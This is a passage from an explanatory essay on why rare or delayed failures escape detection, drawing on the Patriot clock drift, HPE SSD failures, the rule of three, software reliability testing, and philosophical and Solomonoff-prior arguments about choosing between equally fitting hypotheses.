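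After the Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where it will appear next from its speed and the time of the last detection. The system then looks only at a limited area around that point, called the range gate. The clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To make its prediction, the computer had to convert that count into a decimal number, and it could do so with only 24 bits of precision. The resulting error grew in proportion to how long the system had been running:

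| Hours running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. Two weeks before the attack, they had received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

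The Army acted on the data but never did this calculation. Officials assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February and sent a message on 21 February warning of "very long run times" without giving a number. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, and restarting every few hours would have kept the error small.

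A check could have caught this drift only if the record contained the right measurement. The Israeli units had data recorders connected, but American commanders chose not to use theirs because they feared the recorders might unexpectedly shut the system down. The fault would have looked much like a sudden change at around 20 hours in a record that listed only whether the system had tracked each Scud. So whether an error counts as silent or gradual can depend on what the agent records as well as on the mechanism behind the error.

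### Older units and identical copies

When a switch depends on age, an older unit can reveal it before the others reach it, but units of the same age all reach it together. Suppose a plant has 100 identical valves that started on the same day, and each has completed 10,000 cycles without failing. If the plant pools the records, Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure on the next cycle at about one in a million, compared with about one in ten thousand for a single valve. The extra confidence is justified if each cycle carries an independent risk. But if every valve of this design fails on cycle 12,001, the plant has a hundred copies of one record, and at cycle 10,000 the total variation distance from a world where the valves never fail is still zero.

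If the plant had started one valve 3,000 cycles ahead of the others, that valve would fail when the others had completed about 9,000. The operators would then have about 3,000 cycles to replace the rest.

In a real case from computer storage, the server maker HPE warned customers that a fault in some of its solid-state drives would make them fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, and that other models would fail after 40,000 hours, or a little over four and a half years. Companies often spread data over several drives so that the others can make up for one that fails. *Certain HPE SSD Drives Will Brick After 40K Hours* (Fenton, 2020) quotes HPE's warning that drives put into service at the same time would probably fail almost together. Fenton points out that spreading data over them would then offer no protection.

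In July 2022 the website Hacker News went down when its main server failed, followed soon afterwards by its fallback server. The technology news site The Stack linked both failures to the 40,000-hour fault, based on users' posts. The main server had written more data than the fallback, so ordinary wear would probably not have worn out both disks within hours of each other. But the site's hosts had set up the two servers at the same time, so a fault triggered by hours of use could have hit both at about the same time.

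HPE learned of the 40,000-hour fault from a supplier in February 2020. Most of its affected drives could not reach that age before October, so the warning came about eight months before those drives' records could have shown the fault.

Staggered starting dates help only if the switch depends on a unit's own age or use. If it depends on the calendar, for example because the software mishandles a particular date, every unit reaches the switch on the same day.

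### Endurance tests and inspection

An endurance test deliberately ages one unit ahead of those in use. Metal parts can crack after many flights, and a young fleet may show no sign of it. FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) therefore requires manufacturers of large aircraft to show, with evidence from full-scale structural tests, that widespread cracking will not occur within the aircraft's intended service life. US rules let a new type fly before the test is complete, but no aircraft may exceed half the cycles the test structure has completed. After the Dhahran attack, the Army also ran an endurance test on the Patriot to look for other problems that might appear with long running times.

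Software engineers can sometimes make the divergence happen earlier. The Linux operating system kept a 32-bit count of clock ticks that returned to zero 497 days after the machine started. Code that handled this badly could run for more than a year before anyone found out. Schmielau (2001), in *[patch] config option to debug jiffies wraps* offered an optional change that moved the reset to five minutes after the start, so that programmers would find their mistakes early. In 2003 Schmielau posted a version for the development kernel that applied to everyone.

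This works because the programmers knew which counter to set forward. Any accelerated test needs a similar assumption about what causes the switch. Cycling a valve once a second will reveal a part that wears out after 12,000 cycles, but may miss a seal that goes brittle after ten years. The splice also works at the end of the test record, because an environment that switches one cycle after the test stops would have passed it.

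Inspecting the mechanism can reveal a switch before the system reaches it. An engineer who knows the size of the 787's counter and how fast it ticks can work out the day of the overflow by division. Laplace recognised that such knowledge can outweigh any count of past successes. He applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that someone who understood what governs the days and seasons would be far more confident. For the aircraft, such knowledge lowers confidence, because it gives good reason to expect a fault on day 248 even after 247 days without one.

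## Environments that differ only in rare events

Someone who knows the mechanism can calculate when the 787's fault will occur, but nobody can work out in advance which cycle will be the last for a valve that fails at random. The random fault is easier to learn about in one way, because ordinary data can eventually expose it. The small-chance world, where every cycle carries the same small risk of failure, is nearly but not exactly equivalent to the never-fail world. The two assign slightly different probabilities to the record from the first cycle onwards, and the gap grows at a rate that depends on how often failures happen.

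### A valve that fails once in 100,000 cycles

Let the chance of failure be p = 1 in 100,000 per cycle, ten times the figure used earlier. The never-fail valve always produces a clean record, so the total variation distance between the two worlds after n cycles is simply the chance that the other valve has failed by then:

$$\mathrm{TV}=1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

After 10,000 cycles this is about 9.5%, so by the bound on self-checks, the false-alarm and miss rates of any check must add up to at least about 90.5%.

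| Cycles | Chance of at least one failure | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The check that achieves these figures raises an alarm if the valve has ever failed. It never gives a false alarm, so all its errors are misses. A more sophisticated analysis can't improve on it, because all records of the same length without a failure are identical.

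The agent's credences also change slowly as long as no failure occurs. Each cycle without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the world where failure has a small chance by 0.99999. An agent that starts at even odds still gives that world a probability of 47.5% after 10,000 such cycles and 27% after 100,000. A single failure then raises it to 100%.

So the failure itself settles the question, as it did with the delayed switch. At one cycle a minute, the average wait for it is about ten weeks.

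A failure can also leave a misspecified agent with a different wrong model. If the valve in the original example fails on cycle 50,000, the controller has to drop "never fails" and put all its credence in its only other hypothesis, one failure in a hundred cycles. That rate is a thousand times too high. A posterior predictive check would reveal the error at once, since the hypothesis predicts about 500 failures by then.

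The rare event can be something other than a failure, such as a power dip. Suppose the power dips on one cycle in 100,000 in two worlds, and during a dip the valve stays shut in one world but opens in the other. The records agree until the first dip, so the table also applies to this pair. An agent could have a perfect model of everything except what happens during a power dip, and 10,000 cycles would probably not include one.

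### The rule of three

Usually nobody knows p, and an engineer wants to know how large it could be, given a clean record. A valve with failure chance p gets through n cycles cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For any larger p, a clean record would have been less than a one in twenty event. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

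because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 cycles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, thirty times the valve's true rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cycles without a failure. A valve that fails once in 100,000 cycles would run that long without failing only 5% of the time, and even a valve with one-tenth that failure rate would fail at least once about a quarter of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound after n cycles without a failure is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n. If the record contains one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

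A Bayesian who starts, like Laplace, by treating every value of p as equally likely reaches almost the same answer. After n clean trials, they have 95% credence that p is below 3/n. Laplace's figure of 1/(n + 2) is the average value of p under the same credences, which is why it is about a third of the bound.

All these results depend on np, the expected number of failures in the record. When np is below about one, a record will often contain no failures even if the risk is real. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, derives a similar threshold for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the model errs at a rate ε and an auditor has m examples with known answers, miscalibration comparable in size to ε becomes detectable only around mε ≈ 1. The proof fixes this threshold only up to constant factors, so it gives an order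 of magnitude. The corresponding value for the valve after 10,000 cycles is np = 0.1.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Safety engineers faced the same problem when computers took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A test that stops at the first failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies, and that a test with satisfactory error rates would have to observe more than one failure.

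Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should conclude from a test with no failures. For one who starts with no useful prior belief about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ clean hours, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours give an even chance of a thousand more. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer would need to have watched a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. A stronger prior belief could make up for a shorter observation, but nearly all the confidence would then come from the prior. Someone who wants even odds on a million clean hours after testing for a thousand must more or less believe in the million before the test begins.

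Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at the target rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Fixing faults during the test helps less and less as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data for a command and control system, the running time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a program whose failure chance per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach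 their target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Testing can often verify more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention UK nuclear industry guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, verifying that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is often feasible. Butler and Finelli calculate that even their one-in-a-billion target would take only 1.32 years to test for a system that receives one input a day, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing at that speed saves no time. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise claims success in at least one meaningful case but doubts that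 the method is practical in every case.

Twenty years after their original article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed numerical limit, which they had not set because what a test can support depends on the system and the budget. They still held to their main conclusion. Cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked the answers was right. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, even though another part states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

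### Weaker assumptions about a clean run

The rule of three assumes that each cycle is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. The Bayesian version also assumes a particular prior. Researchers have recently tried to find out how much of the confidence comes from these assumptions.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only how likely the chance of failure is to fall in each of a few ranges. The method then finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those statements would allow. With Laplace's uniform prior, an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor commits to the uniform prior's probabilities for only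 three ranges, the worst case requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. So most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 demands came from details of the prior that the assessor might have been unable to defend.

A second paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), also questions whether failures are independent. Its example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the assessor has any doubt that the monitor's failures are independent, a longer run without failures first raises the worst-case confidence in the monitor and then lowers it, eventually to zero. Confidence falls because easy driving conditions can persist, so a bad monitor may get through a very long run without failing. In the worst case, this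 explains the run better than a good monitor with occasional random failures does.

The valve has the same problem if it fails only in frost. Ten thousand cycles in summer don't test it in frost, so the rule of three bounds its failure rate only for summer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) similarly notes that evidence about self-driving cars from autumn and winter is not automatically representative of spring and summer.

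The detail in the log matters too. A monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous, and some logs record only that it failed. This omission makes no difference to Salako and Muhammad's results as long as there are no failures, but after one failure it can leave an assessor much more confident than the evidence justifies. In one of their cases, an assessor whose log records the type of failure needs about ten trillion further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor whose log doesn't. With weaker prior evidence, no number of clean decisions is enough.

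### Pooled logs

An agent need not rely on its own record alone. Suppose 1,000 plants use the same valve, which fails about once every 100,000 cycles, and send their logs to one office. After 10,000 cycles at each plant, the office has data on 10 million cycles and should expect about 100 failures. The chance of seeing none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. The first failure should come much sooner, on average after about 100 cycles per plant.

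Copies of the plant help when the failure is a rare event, because each cycle in each plant is another chance for it to happen. The office learns about the event only after one plant fails, but the other 999 can then act before they have a failure themselves. Copies didn't help with the valve that fails on cycle 12,001, because all the plants reached that cycle together.

For very small risks, though, even a large fleet may provide too little data. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US road death rate in 2022 was about 1.34 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an announcement by Waymo, a driverless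 taxi company, that it had passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on a fleet's death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still slightly above the human rate. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare much sooner.

Pooling also assumes that all the miles are evidence about the same system. The crash reports that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* analyses cover four cities and three versions of Waymo's software in under a year. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much fatality-free driving in one city, or with one version, should count as evidence about another. The driving counts in full only if the assessor is certain that the second city or version is at least as safe as the first. At 99% confidence, there is a range of mileages at which the second needs no testing of its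 own, but at 80% it still needs more driving after 69 million fatality-free miles in the first. If a developer updated an AI system every few weeks, the data from earlier versions would repeatedly be discounted in this way.

### Near-misses and models of the mechanism

An agent might also learn from near-failures, which are usually more common than failures. Suppose the valve closes late once in 1,000 cycles, and one late closing in 100 causes a leak. Leaks then happen once in 100,000 cycles, as before. A record of 10,000 cycles will probably contain no leak but should contain about ten late closings. If the controller logs how long the valve takes to close, it can find these late closings and investigate them.

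The record still doesn't show how dangerous a late closing is. To show that at most one late closing in 100 causes a leak, the controller would need about 300 late closings without a leak, which take 300,000 cycles to collect, as many as before. An engineer could do this much faster on a test bench by making the valve close late 300 times, but only if they know that leaks come from late closings. Late closings would give no warning of a leak with some other cause.

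Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software allows much of this reasoning. An engineer can load a beam beyond its normal stress and infer that it is safe under less, because beams respond to load fairly continuously. Software failures tend to come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so it may be hard to tell that a program nearly failed. Collections of near-misses are also difficult to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the first figure includes near-misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police, and it comes from dividing incidents in several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone.

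A model of how failures happen can predict events too rare to appear in the data, but only if the model is right. Butler and Finelli examine a popular design in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, engineers can calculate that a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours, so the system fails about once in 3 billion hours. But if the teams have made similar mistakes, the real rate of joint failure might be once in 10 million hours. A hundred-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers' measurements would then agree with their model, even though the system fails about 300 times as often as they calculated.

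Butler and Finelli report evidence that independence fails. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Their experiment could detect this only because the programs failed often. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that the independence model is wrong, but can never show that it is right at the extremely low failure rates where engineers want to use it.

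### Records that only survivors keep

So far, every failure has left an entry in some log. Suppose instead that a failure destroys both the plant and its log. Of 1,000 plants, about 905 will still be running after 10,000 cycles. An analyst who pools the surviving logs will find about nine million cycles and no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one in three million on the chance of failure per cycle, which is thirty times lower than the true chance.

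The surviving logs would show no failures whatever the chance of failure, so the distance between the two worlds is zero among survivors, and a check that waits for a recorded failure will never raise an alarm. An easy remedy is for someone outside the plants to keep a list of those that started. With 95 of 1,000 missing after 10,000 cycles, the analyst can work out that the valve fails about once in 100,000 cycles.

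It is less obvious what a lone agent should infer from its own survival. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen because they all miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss. Elliott Sober objected that the prisoner could not have observed anything else, so the observation can't favour one explanation over another. By Sober's reasoning, if a failure would have destroyed a controller, any record it can check will show no such failure, so a clean record should not change the odds it assigns to each possible environment.

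For the valve, it makes little difference who is right. If a controller starts with even odds between "never fails" and "fails once in 100,000 cycles", the probability it gives to the risky valve either stays at 50% or falls to 47.5%. The difference is much larger if the risky valve fails once in 1,000 cycles, because the probability then either stays at 50% or falls below 0.005%.

Leslie's answer seems better for a controller installed in a known plant. Before the first cycle, an engineer can reason that a valve that fails once in 1,000 cycles would almost certainly destroy the plant within 10,000, so the plant's survival to that point would be strong evidence against that failure rate. The controller has no extra information at cycle 10,000 that should change this conclusion. Sober's reasoning applies to an analyst who picks a log from the plants still running, since that log would be clean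 whatever the valve's failure rate. The hard cases lie between these two, where an agent has evidence of its own survival but no information about how many others started.

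## Whether simplicity can choose between hypotheses that fit equally well

A controller's record of 10,000 cycles without a valve failure fits both "the valve never fails" and "the valve fails on cycle 12,001". Most people would choose the first because it is simpler. Philosophers have long argued over whether anything justifies that choice. Since the 1960s there has also been a mathematical theory of how much less credence to give the more complicated hypothesis.

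### Hume, Goodman and Duhem

The philosopher David Hume asked in the 18th century what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) summarise his argument in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Every such conclusion assumes that the future will resemble the past. The only way to support that assumption is to observe that it has held so far and infer that it will continue to hold, which is circular.

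Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even someone who grants that the future will resemble the past has to say in which respects. Suppose his word "grue" covers green things examined before 2050 and blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same evidence. Both extend a past regularity into the future, but they predict different colours for an emerald first examined in 2051.

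The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a different difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. He argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Duhem replied that the prediction also depended on many other assumptions, so the experiment showed that the theory or at least one of those assumptions was false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this claim from physics to all knowledge, and it is now known as the Duhem–Quine thesis.

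Astronomers have faced this difficulty. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory, proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and found Neptune in 1846. They proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist. The discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's theory of general relativity replaced Newton's.

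An agent faces Duhem's problem after an alarm. If the valve's sensor reports a leak on cycle 4,000, the controller's model of either the valve or the sensor may be wrong. Silent errors are a case of Goodman's problem, which arises before any alarm, when several hypotheses fit all the data. The encyclopedia calls Duhem's kind of underdetermination holist and Goodman's kind contrastive.

### Ties that later evidence can break

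Some ties between hypotheses are permanent. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no observation could decide between the two. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl, 2011) proves that, among the kinds of models scientists use, some deterministic ones give the same predictions as random ones at every level of observation. Like globally equivalent environments, such ties do an agent little harm.

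If two hypotheses' predictions start to differ only after a delay, the hypotheses fit equally well at first, but later evidence can break the tie. The same is true if their predictions differ only in rare events, although that tie is only approximate from the start. Either tie can still last for the agent's lifetime if its policy never leads to a situation where the predictions differ.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly used formal learning theory, which studies what methods of inquiry can achieve in every possible world, to sort questions by how firmly data can answer them. For example, anyone who watches the valve through cycle 12,500 will know whether it failed by then, and they know in advance when they will have the answer.

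The question "Will the valve ever fail?" is harder. An agent could answer "no" until the first failure and "yes" from then on. In every possible world, it would eventually settle on the right answer, and it would change its answer at most once. But if the valve never fails, the agent can never declare its answer final. Kelly calls such questions decidable in the limit.

Some questions are not decidable even in the limit, such as "Will the valve go on failing from time to time forever?" Suppose a method could decide this question, and the valve seals on every cycle until the method outputs "no". The method must eventually do so, or it would be wrong about a valve that never fails again. The valve then fails on every cycle until the method outputs "yes". If this pattern repeats, the method keeps changing its answer forever.

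Kelly also used this theory to defend simplicity. Suppose a method starts by answering "yes, the valve will fail". If the valve keeps sealing, the method must eventually switch to "no" to be right about a valve that never fails. The valve could then fail, forcing a second switch. Starting with the simpler answer, "no", limits the worst case to one switch. This is a reason to guess "no" while the record is clean, but it doesn't make "no" probable. The switch to "yes" also comes after the failure, which is too late if the failure destroys the plant.

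### Equal predictions and equal support

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1991 that philosophers had exaggerated the importance of cases where theories make the same predictions. A theory's predictions depend on the available instruments and on background assumptions, both of which change. Two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones after someone invents a better instrument. For example, measuring the wear on the valve's seal could distinguish between the hypotheses about the valve.

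A common reply is that confidence in a theory is at risk as long as the theory always has some rival, even if the rival keeps changing. Splicing guarantees that a theory about the valve will always have a rival. For example, if the seal shows no wear, the valve might still fail on cycle 12,001 because a counter in its software overflows.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same predictions can have different degrees of support. Suppose a theory of how rubber ages has correctly predicted the lifetimes of hundreds of other seals, and it predicts that this one will last 200,000 cycles. The theory's past success is evidence against a failure on cycle 12,001, even though the valve's own record fits both hypotheses equally well. This argument seems right, and it explains why engineers don't worry about every switch someone could invent. But the extra support comes from the records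 of other seals, so the controller can use it only if it has those records or if its designer built the theory of ageing into its prior.

Critics also complain that rival theories are too easy to make. André Kukla proposed a recipe that produces a rival to any theory, by supposing that the world follows the theory when someone is observing it and follows some other theory the rest of the time. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, answers that such recipes only repeat Descartes's worry that an evil demon might be deceiving us, which threatens all knowledge equally. Philip Kitcher wanted sceptics to produce a specific rival before expecting anyone to lose confidence in a theory.

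Most spliced environments should be dismissed in the same way, but some shouldn't. Unlike Kukla's rivals, a spliced environment makes a prediction that people will eventually be able to check. Kitcher's demand for a specific rival is also a poor safety rule. The hypothesis that the Boeing 787's generators would shut down after 248 days was true, but nobody could have named it as a rival until someone found the overflow in the plane's counter.

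### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argues that even transient ties between theories can undermine confidence in a theory if they keep recurring. Whenever scientists decide whether to believe a theory, the existing evidence may support some rival just as well, possibly one that nobody has thought of yet. New evidence can break that tie, but the same problem then arises for the next theory. Stanford cites the history of mechanics from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and then to modern physics, in which the evidence for each theory also supported successors that nobody had imagined.

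One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin had no explanation of inheritance when he wrote the *Origin*. In 1868 he published his "provisional hypothesis of Pangenesis", in which every part of the body gives off tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Later biologists concluded that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, which the parent's body passes on but doesn't make. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford (2006) argues that Darwin failed to conceive of this alternative, rather than considering and rejecting it.

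The main objection is that one scientist's failure to think of an alternative doesn't show that science as a whole failed to. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff considers two replies to this objection and finds neither convincing. Votsis adds that Stanford's main evidence, the theories of Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, is too small a sample to support conclusions about the history of science. These are good reasons to doubt general pessimism about science, but they are less reassuring about the valve controller, because it has only two hypotheses and there are no other investigators to suggest a third.

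*Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* points out that people had often conceived of the successor theory and rejected it. Ptolemy, for example, considered whether the Earth might move and argued that it could not. For a Bayesian agent, rejecting a hypothesis is very different from never conceiving of it, because evidence can raise the small weight of a hypothesis the agent thinks unlikely, but not the zero weight of one it has never considered.

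*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that the harder task for a defender of current theories is to show that no plausible unconceived alternatives remain, and that science may eventually do this. A designer who assumes realizability needs something similar to be true of the agent's hypothesis class from the start.

### Weighing hypotheses by their length

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a class that would leave out nothing a computer could simulate, and a prior over it that favours simplicity. The idea is to write every hypothesis as a computer program and give it a weight that depends on the program's length. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment ν, then

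$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes n more bits to write gets 2⁻ⁿ times as much.

Rathmanner and Hutter show that this preference can come from treating all programs of the same length alike. Suppose every string of five bits is equally likely to encode the program that runs the world. A program that needs only three bits ignores the last two, so four of the 32 strings encode it and its probability is 4/32, or 2⁻³. Only one string encodes a program that needs all five bits, so its probability is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵.

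Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must also favour short descriptions in the long run. There are only finitely many programs of each length, and the weights can't sum to more than one, so the weights must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer. But this argument doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses should have more weight.

### A switch that costs 20 bits

Suppose the program for the never-fail valve needs 20 extra bits to make the valve fail on cycle 12,001. Fourteen bits are enough to pick out one cycle from the first 16,384, which leaves six to encode the failure. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the fixed-count hypothesis, which predicts this failure, gets 2⁻²⁰ (1/1,048,576) times the weight of the never-fail hypothesis. Both fit the first 12,000 cycles perfectly, so the ratio stays the same until cycle 12,001.

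A method that chooses the shortest combined description of the hypothesis and the data will reject the fixed-count hypothesis, because that hypothesis takes 20 more bits to state and describes the record no better. If the fixed-count hypothesis is true, the method will still reject it for as long as the warning could be useful.

An agent that maximises expected reward can't always dismiss the switch so easily. If a failure costs ten million units, the expected loss from the switch on cycle 12,001 is

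$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 9.5\ \text{units}$$

If calling the operator costs one unit and prevents the loss, the controller should call on that cycle.

But the same 20 bits can describe a failure on any of the first 16,384 cycles, and each of those hypotheses gets the same weight. If the controller should call on cycle 12,001, it should also call on all other cycles, which saves the operator no time. If describing a switch took 30 bits, the expected loss would be about 0.009 units per cycle, and the controller should never call because of a possible switch. So a ten-bit difference in program length determines whether the controller should always call or never call.

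The full Solomonoff prior favors some cycle lengths over others, because some numbers have shorter descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n identical observations, the prior gives a different one a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. Under this prior, a break in the pattern is therefore more likely after exactly 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, although very unlikely after either. This suits computer faults rather well. The faulty HPE drives failed after 32,768 hours, which is 2¹⁵, and the 787's 248 days fit a counter that overflows at 2³¹.

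Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that under a Solomonoff prior, confidence that a pattern will never break (for example, that all future rewards will be non-negative) can converge more slowly than any computable function.

### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the computer that runs the programs. In Goodman's example, "grue" means green if examined before 2050 and otherwise blue, so it seems more complicated than "green". But suppose a community's basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before 2050 and otherwise green. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem more complicated to them.

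The choice of language can change the length of a hypothesis by only a limited amount. A program written for one universal computer will run on another if a translator program comes first, so the hypothesis's lengths on the two computers differ by at most the length of a translator. This limit doesn't grow with the amount of data, so if two hypotheses make different predictions, a long enough record will normally outweigh the effect of language.

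When two hypotheses fit the record equally well, the data cannot outweigh an initial preference for the shorter one. Suppose the never-fail hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the fixed-count hypothesis on one computer. Another computer has a built-in command for a valve that fails on cycle 12,001, which makes the fixed-count hypothesis 20 bits shorter. Throughout the same 12,000 clean cycles, an agent using the first computer will favour the never-fail hypothesis by about a million to one, while an agent using the second will favour the fixed-count hypothesis by the same odds.

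Few people would choose the second computer. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in many more successful predictions. Preferring entrenched words is sensible for a designer who has to choose a language, but it assumes that past success will continue. Hume said nobody could justify that assumption without circular reasoning.

### Few errors and fatal errors

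The strongest argument for the Solomonoff prior is a limit on how often it can mislead an agent. Let ξ be the agent's overall prediction, the average of all its hypotheses' predictions under its current credences. Let μ be the true environment, and let x range over the possible observations at step t. The total expected squared error of the agent's predictions, over all time, satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{x}\bigl(\xi(x\mid h_{<t})-\mu(x\mid h_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

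where h_{<t} is the history before step t. With a Solomonoff prior, the right-hand side is about 0.69 times the length of the truth in bits. If the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 69. A 20-bit switch raises the limit to about 83.

The proof is short if the true environment leaves nothing to chance. Let p_t be the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened at step t. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of the whole record under the agent's mixture of hypotheses. That is at least w(μ), because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p,

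$$\sum_t (1-p_t)\;\le\;-\sum_t \ln p_t\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* loosely interprets totals like these as the number of prediction errors. Because each total is finite, the errors must eventually become rare or small.

But one error may be enough to destroy the plant. Suppose the controller considers only the never-fail valve and the fixed-count valve, treats the second as about a million times less probable, and the valve is in fact the fixed-count one. Both hypotheses predict the first 12,000 cycles correctly, so the controller makes no error on them. On cycle 12,001, it gives failure a probability of about one in a million, and the valve fails. This rules out the never-fail valve, and the controller never makes another error. Its total error, in the measure from the proof, is just under one, far below the limit of about 14.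 The bound gives an error that loses ten million units the same weight as an error about the weather.

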